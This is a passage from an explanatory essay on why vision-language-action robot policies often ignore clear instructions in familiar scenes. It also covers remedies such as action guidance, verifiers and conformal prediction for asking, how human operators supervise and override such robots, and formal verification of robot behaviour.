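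The random-sentence test shows that these policies do not simply ignore language. Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with sentences like "The rusty lamp is resting next to the pizza" and counted how often the robot still did the original task. On the Object group, success fell from 98.2% to 64.9% for π0.5 and from 98.5% to 52.8% for GR00T N1.7. FastWAM still succeeded 87.0% of the time and LingBot-VA 49.2%. On the Goal group, where the scene alone does not determine the task, all four fell to between 4% and 12%. An irrelevant sentence can thus disrupt the robot's movement even in scenes where a clear request fails to redirect it.

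Replacing nouns with random ones reduced success much less, and π0.5 still succeeded on 96.6% of the Object tasks. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers' program could replace "basket" but not "milk" or "ketchup", so in some tasks the instruction would still have named the object to pick up.

### The instruction is in the network but seldom decides

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 retain the name of the requested object. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, on the part of the network that processes the instruction. The probe identified the named object almost perfectly, both before and after *fine-tuning*, the extra training that adapts a general model to particular tasks, so the networks had retained the word. This is a modest finding, because the word was in the input. *Seeing Is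 Not Reaching* (2026) adds that a successful probe does not establish that the model has located the named object in the image or uses it to guide the action.

The attention analysis measures how much each part of the input contributes to the computation of the movement. The instruction's share for π0.5 was 26% to 28% on LIBERO, 9.7% on the real robot and about 1.7% on RoboTwin, a simulated two-armed benchmark. Its share for GR00T N1.7 ranged from about 12% to 23%. Jiang and colleagues treat these shares as low but do not call them the cause. That seems right, because the share for π0.5 was nearly three times as high on LIBERO as on the real robot, yet the model went for the wrong object more than 80% of the time in both. When they changed the request in one example from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, the network's attention from the new word still fell on the tomato sauce.

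*Seeing Is Not Reaching* provides some causal evidence that π0.5 can use the words of an instruction to pick out an object and move toward it. Researchers copied the model's internal image data from a run with one instruction into a run with another, and this could redirect the arm to the other object. In familiar scenes, however, something else usually outweighs the instruction's influence.

### How far the finding reaches

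All four policies had been fine-tuned on the benchmarks, and fine-tuning is the stage at which a policy can learn to associate a scene with a single task. Before fine-tuning, π0.5's internal representations of instructions grouped by the object named in the instruction, but afterwards those in the middle layers grouped mainly by scene. The physical test also covered only six scenes and one kind of task, picking up an object and putting it in a basket.

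Fang and colleagues got milder results on a physical Franka arm. They fine-tuned π0.5 on one main task per scene, then instructed it to do others. It succeeded on 50% of attempts with a cube and 60% with a toy basketball, neither of which appeared in the fine-tuning data. In four of the five failures with the cube, the robot followed the trained task instead. The rate at which a robot takes the wrong object depends on how its makers adapted it, so the 5.8% figure does not apply to every version of π0.5 or to robots in general.

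Jiang and colleagues did not test the strongest closed systems. The nearest evidence comes from *π0.7* (2026), a report by Physical Intelligence, the maker of π0.5, on a later model trained with much more varied data and more detailed prompts. In the company's data, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When testers asked for the reverse, π0.7 did far better than π0.5 and π0.6. Another reversed task, moving food from a microwave to a fridge, worked only with help from a second network that generates an image of the intended result. Physical Intelligence designed and scored these tests and compared only its own models. The tests are good evidence that training can reduce the failure, but they don't show how often π0.7 would take the wrong object in Jiang and colleagues' scenes.

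### More than one task per scene

If the cause is that each scene always comes with the same task, the obvious remedy is to record several tasks in each scene. Hou and Zhao tried this with π0.5. Training on a single new task raised its success from 3.75% to 90%, but a policy trained on only one task can memorise it and ignore the instruction. Training on five new tasks and one original task raised success on the five from 0% to 28%. When they mixed in all 40 original tasks, the gain shrank to 4%. With 16 new tasks and no original ones, success fell from 26.2% to 6.2%. Hou and Zhao interpret these results as a fundamental limit of current VLAs. However, their experiment was small and used a light form of fine-tuning on one graphics card, and the results for π0.7 suggest that far more varied data can do better.

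Fang and colleagues found that even one or two demonstrations of an alternative task can help a physical robot arm perform it. They gave 20 demonstrations of the main task to π0.5, along with zero, one or two of each alternative, and then tried four alternatives ten times each. The robot succeeded on 3 of 40 attempts with no demonstrations of the alternatives, 8 of 40 with one of each, and 22 of 40 with two.

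### Amplifying the effect of the words

A second remedy, *counterfactual action guidance*, leaves the trained policy as it is. At each step, the software computes one movement with the instruction and another from the image alone. The difference between them estimates what the words contributed, and the software enlarges it:

a = a_image + ω(a_instruction − a_image)

With ω = 1 this is the ordinary policy. As a simplified example, let the movement be one number, with the blue box at −10 and the red box at +10, and suppose an arm trained on blue is asked for the red box. From the image alone it aims at −8. Adding the instruction moves its aim by 6, to −2, which is still on the blue side. Setting ω to 1.5 multiplies that shift to 9, so the arm aims at 1, just past the middle. With ω = 3 it aims at 10, the position of the red box, and with ω = 4 it overshoots to 16. Fang and colleagues found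 that too much guidance makes the robot clumsy.

They used 1.5 for π0.5. On LIBERO-CF, the share of runs in which it touched the requested object rose from 30.8% to 40.5%, and task success rose from 13.2% to 16.8%. A separately trained image-only network gave a cleaner comparison and raised the two figures to 46.3% and 21.7%. π0.5 still completed the old task in 36.2% of runs, more often than the requested one. On the physical arm, guidance raised average success by 17.2 points. It also added to the benefit of extra demonstrations, raising the 3, 8 and 22 successes to 8, 20 and 30. Guidance increased the time needed to compute a movement from 80 to about 130 milliseconds, and it cannot supply a skill that the policy lacks.

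*Seeing Is Not Reaching* criticises this method for amplifying two effects of an instruction at once. The instruction can help the network find the object in the image, but it can also directly trigger a familiar motion, wherever the object is. The paper proposes strengthening the first effect and suppressing the second.

Lian and colleagues instead changed what training rewards. Their method, LangForce, trains an image-only branch alongside the full policy and adds a reward for the difference:

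log π(a | v, ℓ) − log p(a | v) = log p(ℓ | v, a) − log p(ℓ | v)

The right-hand side measures how much seeing the movement helps us guess the instruction. In a bin with equal numbers of "blue" and "red" demonstrations, a reach towards red might raise the probability of "red" from 0.5 to 0.95, a gain of 0.93 bits. In the bin where 99% of demonstrations say "blue", a typical demonstration can gain at most 0.015 bits, so the reward provides little signal where the problem is worst. Lian and colleagues call collecting more ambiguous scenes the more fundamental solution, and offer LangForce as a way to use existing data.

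The measured gains are still substantial. On a simulated benchmark called SimplerEnv, average success rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. A change in the network's design accounted for 2.3 points of that gain, and the new objective accounted for the rest. A physical arm picking up four kinds of vegetable succeeded on 97 of 120 attempts, up from 71. It succeeded on 9 of 30 attempts with a block of a colour absent from training, up from 2. The extra branch runs only during training, so the robot is no slower in use. However, success rates do not separate following instructions from grasping well, so some of the improvement may come from better grasping.

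### Scoring several movements before making one

Many policies start from random noise, so the software can draw several candidate movements and choose among them. *VeriSpace* (2026) describes the general procedure, in which the software freezes the policy, samples several actions, has a second network (the *verifier*) score each one, and executes the highest-scoring action.

*Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents CoVer, a verifier that checks a robot's proposed movements against the operator's instruction. CoVer learns from recorded demonstrations to match each movement to the image and instruction recorded with it, rather than to those from other recordings. Before the robot starts, a language model rewords the operator's instruction, giving eight wordings in all. At every step, the robot's policy proposes five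 movements for each wording. CoVer scores all 40 movements against the original instruction, picks the wording with the highest average score, and then picks the highest-scoring movement for that wording.

Kwok and colleagues tested π0 in simulation with deliberately awkward instructions. It succeeded on 41.5% of familiar tasks and 29.7% of unfamiliar ones. Training it on reworded instructions raised the first figure only to 44%, but combining that training with CoVer raised the two figures to 65.5% and 62.0%. On two tasks with a physical arm, π0 with CoVer had success rates 30 and 60 percentage points higher than the policy it was compared with. On a harder benchmark, CoVer raised the success rate of the stronger π0.5 from 3.8% to only 13.1%.

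A verifier can only choose from the candidate movements the policy proposes. If one candidate in 20 heads for the requested box and the draws are independent, 40 candidates will include at least one such movement 87% of the time, but only 18% of the time if the proportion is one in 200. More candidates also take longer. In Kwok and colleagues' timings, generating and scoring one candidate from π0.5 took 63 milliseconds, while 32 candidates took 873 milliseconds, during which a moving box may change position.

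What the verifier was trained to score highly also matters. The verifier in *Verify, Act, Distill* (2026) takes image features and a candidate movement, and gives higher scores to movements closer to those in successful recordings. These scores can pick out the better grasp, but if every recording from a scene shows the robot picking up the blue box, movements towards the blue box will score higher whatever the operator has asked for.

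### Asking when the instruction is unclear

None of these remedies helps when the operator says "pick up the box" and the bin holds two boxes. The arm could follow the instruction perfectly and still pick up the wrong one, so it should ask which box the operator means. But a robot that asks every time would be useless, and a language model's stated confidence is not a reliable guide to when to ask.

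Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, addressed this with a system called KnowNo. A language model lists a few possible next actions and gives each a probability. KnowNo then uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns such probabilities into a set of plausible answers with a known error rate. The recipe has five steps:

1. Collect N example situations like those the robot will meet, and have a person mark the correct action in each. This is the *calibration set*.
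2. Score each example as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct action. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate ε. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
4. In a new situation, keep every action whose probability is at least 1 − q.
5. If exactly one action remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask.

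With 19 examples and an error rate of 10%, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is the second-highest score. If that score is 0.70, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.30. For "pick up the box", the model gives the blue box 0.52, the red box 0.41 and a roll of tape 0.07. Two actions remain, so the robot asks which box the operator means. For "pick up the box of soap", the model gives the blue box 0.91 and no other option more than 0.06, so the robot picks up the blue box without asking.

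The set is guaranteed to contain the correct action at least 90% of the time, however poor the language model is. A poor model produces larger sets, so the robot asks more questions. If the person always answers correctly, the robot chooses the correct action at least 90% of the time. For a task with several steps, KnowNo scores each example by the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence.

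That 90% is an average over situations and over possible calibration sets. With 19 examples, about one calibration set in 20 would give a true rate below 77%, while 400 examples would usually keep it within three points of 90%. The figure also doesn't apply separately to the times when the robot acts without asking. Suppose the robot receives 100 instructions, asks for help with 60 of them and gets all of those right. It could be wrong on 10 of the 40 it handled alone, an error rate of 25%, and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee also requires new situations to come from the same source as the examples, so it no longer holds if the warehouse starts to stock a new product or a new operator uses different phrases.

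Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions and relax that last condition. Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, give the language model worked examples of reasoning about ambiguity, which makes its probabilities more informative, so the robot asks the operator fewer unnecessary questions. Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, replace the fixed threshold with one that adapts during use. Their robot widens its range of plausible movements when an expert's correction falls outside it and narrows the range when the correction falls inside. This controls the long-run rate of misses even if conditions change, as long as the expert keeps giving some feedback.

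KnowNo's guarantee covers the robot's choice of action but not the movement that follows. Once the operator has answered "the red one", a separate policy has to carry out the instruction. If that policy learned from a bin where the correct box was always blue, it may pick up the blue box even when the instruction is clear.

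## Can an operator control a robot whose behaviour they cannot predict?

If a clear instruction doesn't determine which box the arm will pick up, the operator has to watch the arm and step in when it goes wrong. Engineers call this *supervisory control*, in which a person sets the goal, monitors the machine and intervenes only when necessary. The operator has to expect a certain behaviour, notice when the robot departs from it, understand what has gone wrong, choose a response and carry it out before harm occurs.

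Unpredictability makes each of these steps harder. If the arm takes a different route on each run, a reach towards the red box looks at first like another harmless detour. After noticing the error, the operator may not know whether the camera has moved or the policy has failed to follow the instruction, and the two call for different responses. The operator may also not know whether to step in at all. π0.5 recovered from 8 of its 26 errors in Yu and Qiu's trials, so an operator who stepped in every time would sometimes have interrupted a robot that was about to recover.

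An operator can control a robot without predicting its exact movements, but they need to know which movements are normal and be able to recognise an abnormal one in time to act.

### How variation uses up the time to respond

Suppose a driver is supervising an automated car as it approaches a stationary lorry at 14 metres per second, or about 50 km/h. If the driver takes t seconds to respond and the brakes slow the car at b metres per second squared, the distance needed to stop from speed v is

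d = vt + v²/2b

With an assumed response time of 1 second and braking of 7 m/s², that is 14 + 14 = 28 metres.

Two cars that brake automatically can be equally reliable even if only one gives its driver time to recognise a failure and correct it. In this example, each driver needs 28 metres to stop. The first car always starts to brake 40 metres from an obstacle, so if it hasn't braked by then, its driver knows that something is wrong and has 12 metres to spare. The second car normally stops in time too, but it starts to brake anywhere between 40 and 20 metres away, gently if it starts early and harder if it starts late. Its driver can't tell a late start from a failure until the car is 20 metres away, and a driver who waits that long will hit the obstacle at about 38 km/h. A driver who always steps in at 28 metres will avoid the crash but, if every starting point is equally likely, will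 also override the car on 40% of the runs in which it would have stopped by itself.

One second is an optimistic response time for a driver who has stopped paying attention. If the driver takes 3 seconds, they need 56 metres and can't rescue either car. In a paper on returning control to drivers, Schwarz divides a takeover into taking the controls, looking back at the road and stabilising the vehicle, so a driver with both hands on the wheel may not yet control the car. Schwarz also cites evidence that drivers respond significantly more slowly to a critical event when taking over from automation than when already driving.

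The warehouse arm allows even less time. A gripper moving at half a metre per second covers the last 20 centimetres in 0.4 seconds, so the operator will probably see which box it is heading for too late to prevent the grasp. The operator has a better chance of stopping the box while it is on the belt.

### Attention fades as the machine improves

An operator's response time also depends on what the robot has done before. People who have watched a machine work perfectly for hours tend to monitor it less, an effect researchers call *automation complacency*.

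A meta-analysis of 18 experiments compared versions of the same task with more and less automation. More automation was associated with better performance while everything worked (a rank correlation of +0.51, on a scale from −1 to +1), but with worse performance when the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). It was also associated with lower awareness of the situation (−0.29). The difference in performance was largest in experiments where the automation went from presenting information to choosing the action, with correlations of +0.68 while it worked and −0.90 when it failed. A robot running a VLA is well past that point, since it chooses its actions and carries them out.

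The −0.90 figure seems to come from only two experiments. The analysis also recorded only the order of statistically significant differences, so it doesn't show how much worse people became. The experiments varied how much of the job the machine did, whereas the usual worry about robots is how rarely they fail. It is plausible that the result also applies to rare failures, because doing more of the job and failing less often both leave the operator with less to do, but this analysis did not test that.

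A more reliable robot could let more errors through if its operator catches a smaller share of them. Suppose a robot arm makes 200 errors in 10,000 picks, an error rate of 2%, and its operator catches 90% of them, so 20 wrong boxes get through. The manufacturer then cuts the error rate to 0.5%. The arm now makes only 50 errors, but the operator sees them so rarely that they catch only half, and 25 wrong boxes get through. If the operator caught 70% instead, only 15 would get through and customers would be better off than before the change. Even then, the operator would have less control over the remaining errors, because they would miss 30% of them instead of 10%.

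### When an alarm makes people worse

A warning system could make up for fading attention, but only if it is right often enough. Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, pooled experiments in which people could see all the raw information and knew that the aid made mistakes. They estimated that people did worse with an aid than without one when the aid was right less than about 70% of the time. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, made a more formal analysis of 12 studies for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They put the threshold at 65%, but this figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%.

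A bad aid can make people perform worse than they would with no aid, probably because they don't ignore it. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people may keep depending on an aid that is right less than about 75% of the time, even when they would do better to disregard it.

The threshold doesn't transfer easily to robots. Rein and colleagues asked whether a program that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to air traffic controllers. The program passed easily if they gave it credit for every pair of aircraft it correctly didn't flag, and failed if they gave it no such credit. The same problem would arise with our arm. If the arm errs on 2% of picks, an alarm that never sounds is right on 98% of them but useless.

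For the operator, it matters more how often an alarm is true when it sounds. Suppose an alarm sounds on 90% of wrong picks and on 5% of correct ones. When the arm errs on 2% of 10,000 picks, there are 180 true alarms and 490 false ones, so 27% are true. When the arm improves to 0.5%, there are 45 true alarms and about 498 false ones, so only 8% are true. The alarm hasn't changed, but the better robot has given its operator a good reason to stop listening to it. (Rein and colleagues looked for a minimum acceptable value of this percentage but found no statistically reliable relationship with performance in their 12 studies.)

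### Trusting a robot the right amount

People can also rely too little on a reliable machine. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants decided whether a signal was present, with help from a fairly accurate aid that also reported its level of certainty. The paper compared their decisions with several models of how two sources of information might be combined. Participants did little better than the least efficient of these models and combined information much less efficiently than pairs of people do.

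This is consistent with the findings on complacency. In the signal task, participants made their own judgement on every trial and seem to have given it too much weight. A person who only watches a robot makes no such judgement, and their attention can drift. Both have a problem with *trust calibration*, which means matching one's reliance on a machine to its actual reliability.

Calibration is slow because errors are rare. An arm whose error rate has tripled from 2% to 6% will still complete ten picks in a row without a mistake more than half the time. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes in a Sequential Binary Task* (2024) found that people in virtual reality judged the reliability of a simulated object-sorting robot before they had seen enough to do so. *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette and Wagner,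 2015) found that a single failure by a robot guide caused a significant loss of trust in the next round.

The timing of failures matters as well. *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which participants operated a robot whose autonomy became less reliable at different points in the run. The drops in reliability changed how much participants trusted the robot, and when and how often they switched between its levels of autonomy. But their trust was more closely tied to their own actions than to the robot's performance, which suggests it may not have matched how reliable the robot was.

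Researchers usually ask about trust after a run, by which time people may have forgotten how they felt earlier. *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) measured it during the run. The study found that early drops in reliability caused a loss of trust that a questionnaire at the end would have missed, and that trust was slow to change. When the robot displayed its level of confidence, people changed how they divided control with it, whether or not they trusted it more. This is encouraging, because designing a good display may be easier than getting every operator to trust the robot the right amount.

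According to a summary of this research programme on Grantome, a database of research grants, feedback on the robot's status can raise trust but also adds to the operator's workload. The summary also reports that people trusted the robot more when they knew less about its situation. An operator's confidence is therefore poor evidence that they are in control.

### One operator and several robots

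Companies that run fleets would like one remote operator to supervise several robots. That would be hard with robots like the humanoid in Tommoro's test, which ran for an average of 137 seconds between interventions. Suppose each intervention takes 30 seconds, the operator can help only one robot at a time, and the robots need help at random and independently. With two robots, the operator will be busy with the other one about 18% of the times a robot needs help. With four, the operator will be busy about half the time.

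If a robot has stopped safely and is waiting for advice, the delay only reduces output. The delay is much worse if the robot is still moving and the operator needs to stop it. The assumption of independence is also optimistic, since robots that run the same policy have the same weaknesses, and a change in lighting could cause several to fail within the same minute. The operator also has to work out what each robot was doing before they can help it, so 30 seconds may be too short when failures are unfamiliar.

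### Movement that reveals the goal

Engineers can give the operator more time by changing how the robot moves. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties of movement. A movement is *predictable* if it is what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly work it out from the movement.

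Predictability and legibility can conflict. Suppose the blue and red boxes are 20 centimetres apart and the gripper starts midway between them, some distance back. The most predictable reach for the red box is a straight line, but early on it looks almost the same as a reach for the blue one. A legible reach swings towards the red side at once. If the operator needs to see 5 centimetres of sideways movement to tell the difference, they have to wait until halfway through a straight reach, which is 1 second into a 2-second reach. An arc that covers those 5 centimetres in 0.4 seconds gives them an extra 0.6 seconds to react.

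Dragan and colleagues turned legibility into a score that a motion planner can maximise. At each moment, the planner estimates the probability that an observer would assign to the true goal, given the movement so far:

P(goal | movement so far) ∝ P(movement so far | goal) × P(goal)

The score is an average of these probabilities over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part. The predictability score instead measures how efficient the path is. This assumes that people expect robots to take efficient paths.

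They tested the distinction with online videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot and a person, each reaching for one of two objects. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Others already knew the goal and judged how well the movement matched their expectations. On the whole, people identified the goal sooner from the legible movements, but found that the predictable ones matched their expectations better.

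The better choice for a warehouse arm depends on who is watching. The exaggerated arc would help an operator who needs to catch wrong picks, while the straight line would be safer for a colleague who works beside the arm and already knows which box it is fetching. Both depend on the robot settling on a goal before it moves. A policy that produces a new chunk of movement every second or so can start by clearly reaching for one box and finish at the other.

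### Measuring the operator's share of the outcome

An operator may have the authority to override a robot and still make almost no difference to what happens. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure the difference a person makes. They start with the entropy, or uncertainty, of the final outcome and ask how much of it remains once we know everything the automation did. They attribute the remainder to the human. When the machine recommends one of two options, Y, and a person makes the final choice, X, the human share is

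Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X)

The share is 0 if we could work out every choice from the machine's recommendation, and 1 if the recommendation doesn't help us predict the choice at all. Douer and Meyer call this share *causal responsibility*, and it does not measure blame.

Suppose a scanner at the end of the warehouse belt recommends releasing or holding each box, and an operator makes the final decision. In a test batch, half the boxes are wrong, and the scanner makes the correct recommendation for 90% of the right boxes and 90% of the wrong ones. If the operator releases half the boxes overall, the entropy of their decisions, H(X), is 1 bit. If they override 10% of the release recommendations and 10% of the hold recommendations, the entropy of their decisions given the recommendations, H(X | Y), is 0.47 bits, so their share is 47%.

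| How the operator decides | Human share | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the scanner | 0% | 90% |
| Overrides it exactly when it is wrong | 47% | 100% |
| Overrides it at random, one time in ten | 47% | 82% |
| Overrides it equally often, but only when it is right | 47% | 80% |
| Ignores it and tosses a coin | 100% | 50% |

The measure gives an expert the same score as someone rolling a ten-sided die, and it gives the highest score to someone tossing a coin. It shows how much the outcome varied independently of the machine, which is only part of what most people mean by control.

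Douer and Meyer do not raise this objection in the 2018 paper. Their main calculations avoid it by assuming a rational operator, who knows how good the machine is, combines its advice with their own information in the best way, and so would never decide by rolling a die. If the operator also weighs errors in the same way as the machine's designers, the human share falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling the two cases apart, and is close to zero once it is more than three times as good. They conclude that putting a person "in the loop" doesn't guarantee that the person matters.

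The model also doesn't account for time, so it can give the same score to an operator who must approve every action and to one who can only veto an action already under way. The driver who needed 56 metres shows that a veto is useless to someone who can't respond in time.

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2020), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the model to a common fault in a dairy. The automation was so much better than the worker at recognising the fault that it was best to follow it every time, so the worker's calculated share of responsibility was zero. Managers and other outside observers still tended to hold the worker much more responsible than that.

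### What happens when people override a better machine

Real people don't follow the best strategy, so their measured share can differ from the ideal one. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested this with 60 students who played quality inspectors. The students judged from the height of a rectangle on a screen whether it represented a sound or defective item, and an aid showed its own classification with a red or green light. The heights were easy to tell apart for half the students and hard for the other half, and each student did 100 trials with an accurate aid and 100 with a poor one. The first two columns below show how often the student and the aid would each be right alone, if they had no bias towards either answer.

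| Student alone | Aid alone | Ideal human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% |

In the second row, the weaker students should almost always have deferred to the accurate aid, but their share of responsibility was nearly four times the ideal. Their decisions were correct roughly 84% of the time, compared with 87% for the aid alone. Douer and Meyer attribute this to students overestimating their own ability. It is also evidence for the objection about random overriding, because these students scored higher on responsibility by making the results worse.

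The gap between the measured and ideal shares is a partial reply. An operator who has only the scanner's recommendation should always follow it, so their ideal share is zero, and a measured share of 47% would identify the die-roller. But the gap wouldn't identify an operator who could always tell when the scanner was wrong and chose to override it only when it was right, because their ideal and measured shares would both be 47%.

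A later paper comes closer to an answer, although it doesn't present itself as one. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, add a score for how reasonable a single decision was, given what the person knew at the time. If U is the expected value of an action, the score is

exp(U of the chosen action − U of the best action)

The best action scores 1, and much worse actions score close to 0. In their example, a warning system reports a signal, and on that evidence alone a signal would be 72% likely. But the operator has seen strong evidence against a signal, and the two pieces of evidence together make one only 8% likely. The operator rejects the warning, which turns out to have been correct. Despite the bad outcome, the decision to reject scores 1, because rejecting had an expected value of 7.6 and accepting −8.4. By the same test,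 an operator who overrode the scanner on the roll of a die, or against the evidence of their own eyes, would score close to 0.

This second score separates good overrides from bad ones, but its value depends on the units used for payoffs. An action worth 0.25 less than the best one scores 78%. If we record the same payoffs in units a tenth of the size, the difference becomes 2.5 and the score drops to 8%. An investigator would also have to establish what the operator could see and how bad each outcome would have been. If the robot behaves differently on every run, it may be hard to reconstruct what the operator could see before an accident, and a replay might not produce the same movement.

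## What can be proved about a robot before it is deployed?

An operator who has 0.4 seconds to stop a gripper would want to know in advance that it cannot do certain things. Testing would take millions of picks just to show that an injury is very unlikely. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a model of the system meets a precisely written requirement. The proof covers every case in the model, including cases nobody would have thought to test, but nothing the model leaves out.

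### From a sentence to a formula

Engineers usually begin by describing the robot and its surroundings as a set of *states*, with rules for moving from one state to the next. Suppose a sensor watches the warehouse bin for hands, and the arm stops when the sensor reports one. Each state consists of three yes-or-no facts: whether a hand is in the bin, whether the sensor reports a hand, and whether the arm is still. The model advances in steps of a tenth of a second. A hand can enter or leave the bin at any step, the sensor's report is one step late, and the arm takes one more step to respond.

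The requirement is that the arm stops when someone reaches into the bin. To make this precise, engineers write it in *temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) builds the most common version, *linear temporal logic*, from simple statements such as "the robot is in the lab" and two operators, *next* (X) and *until* (U). Two more follow from these, *eventually* (F) and *always* (G). One translation of our requirement is

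G(hand → X still)

This means that whenever a hand is in the bin, the arm is still one step later.

A *model checker* is a program that starts from the initial state, follows every possible step and looks for a sequence that breaks the formula. Here it immediately finds one in which a hand enters while the arm is moving, and one step later the sensor reports the hand but the arm hasn't stopped. Such a sequence is called a *counterexample*, and it shows the engineers how the failure happens. They could buy a faster sensor or accept the weaker requirement G(hand → XX still), which allows two steps. The weaker formula holds on every path through the model's eight reachable states. At half a metre per second, the gripper can travel 10 centimetres in those two steps, so someone still has to decide whether that is safe enough.

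The dominant approach in the field combines requirements written in temporal logic, a model of the system's states and the transitions between them, and model checking. The survey *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025) found 90 papers that used temporal logic for their requirements, more than used any other notation. Of the 65 that combined it with a state-transition model, 58 used model checking.

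The main limit on what can be proved is the number of states in the model of the robot. Each extra yes-or-no fact can double that number, so 30 such facts allow about a billion states. Model checkers can routinely handle millions of states, and far more if the model has a regular structure. That is enough for a robot's decision rules but not for its camera images.

Writing the right formula can be just as hard. In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) call knowing which properties to specify one of the biggest bottlenecks in formal methods. They review their work with FRET, a NASA tool that turns restricted English into temporal logic. One of their requirements for an inspection rover was "Rover shall always satisfy battery > 0". If an engineer leaves out "always", FRET uses "eventually" instead, and a rover that starts with a full battery and then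 runs flat would meet the requirement.

### When the outcome depends on chance

In our model, the sensor never misses a hand. To allow for parts that fail at random, engineers use a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state.

Suppose each attempt to grasp a box succeeds with probability 0.90, fails harmlessly with probability 0.08, and drops the box with probability 0.02. After a harmless failure the arm tries again. The requirement is that the chance of ever dropping the box is at most 1%, which engineers write as P≤0.01(F drop). Call that chance x. The arm either drops the box on this attempt or fails harmlessly and faces the same chance again:

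x = 0.02 + 0.08x

x = 0.02/0.92 ≈ 0.022

The chance is about 2.2%, so the arm fails the requirement.

The calculation is exact, but its result depends on the estimated 0.02 probability of a drop on each grasp. If the true probability is 0.009, the chance of an eventual drop is 0.98% and the arm passes, but at 0.010 the chance is 1.09% and it fails. If the engineers based their estimate on two drops in 100 grasps, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 7.0%, which corresponds to a chance of an eventual drop between 0.6% and 7.6%. They would need to test more grasps to determine whether the arm passes.

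The structure of the model can also be wrong. This one assumes that a second attempt is as safe as the first. If a failed grasp tends to leave the box on its side, raising the chance of a drop on each retry to 0.10, the total rises to 2.9%.

Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, found that model checking overestimated a real robot's success rate and simulation underestimated it. The robot, BERT 2, hands a table leg to a person and should let go only when its sensors show that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand in the right place and is pulling. At least 95% of handovers were required to succeed. The model checker calculated a success rate of 99.9995%, simulation gave 80%, and the physical robot succeeded in 88 of 100 trials with ten volunteers.

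The model had left out the possibility that the gripper might lose its hold. It had also allowed each sensor any number of fresh readings, so a wrong one hardly mattered. Webster and colleagues corrected both faults, using failure rates from the trials. They also added a software crash that had occurred once in 500 later simulations and never in the physical trials. The new success rate was the product of four probabilities, for the pressure sensor, the location sensor, the grip and the planning software:

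0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

The corrected model agrees with the trials almost exactly, which Webster and colleagues count as corroboration. This corroboration is weak because nearly all of the model's failure rates came from those same trials. The comparison was still useful because it revealed what the first model had omitted. The trials alone are enough to reject the 95% requirement, since their confidence interval runs from 80% to 93%.

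### Computing a controller from the requirement

Model checking tests a controller that somebody has already written. *Controller synthesis* starts from the requirement and computes a controller that meets it, if one exists.

Suppose our arm can also use a slower grip, which succeeds with probability 0.80, fails harmlessly with probability 0.195 and drops the box with probability 0.005. The chance of an eventual drop is 0.005/0.805, or 0.6%, so a synthesis program would choose the slow grip. It would need an average of 1.24 attempts per box instead of 1.09. A Markov chain with choices like this is a *Markov decision process*. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a review, describes the same technique for tasks such as inspecting three sensors in any order while avoiding a forbidden area. Some robots run the calculation on board and repeat it as their map changes.

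Synthesis is harder than checking because the program must find a good response to everything that might happen around the robot. For unrestricted linear temporal logic, the worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Engineers therefore use coarse maps and simpler kinds of formula.

### What a robot decides, given what it believes

Some robots make decisions with a *rational agent*, a program that stores explicit beliefs and goals and chooses among written plans. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2012) showed how to check such programs directly by running the code through every possible sequence of events. Engineers could use this method to prove that the agent never chooses to move the arm if it believes a hand is in the bin.

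The proof doesn't cover whether the agent's belief is true. If the camera mistakes a gloved hand for a red box, the agent can follow its rule and still injure someone. Leaving the camera out makes the proof feasible, though, because the checker only has to try "hand" and "no hand" instead of every possible image. The checker runs real code, which is slow, so the method suits small decision-making programs that sit on top of other software.

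The Care-O-bot home assistant is one of the 11 case studies in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*. It worked in a house at the University of Hertfordshire. Sensors tracked the state of the house and its occupants, and high-level rules controlled the robot's movement, speech and lights. *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) explains that researchers translated those rules into Brahms, a language for modelling how people and machines work together, and then into the language of the model checker SPIN.

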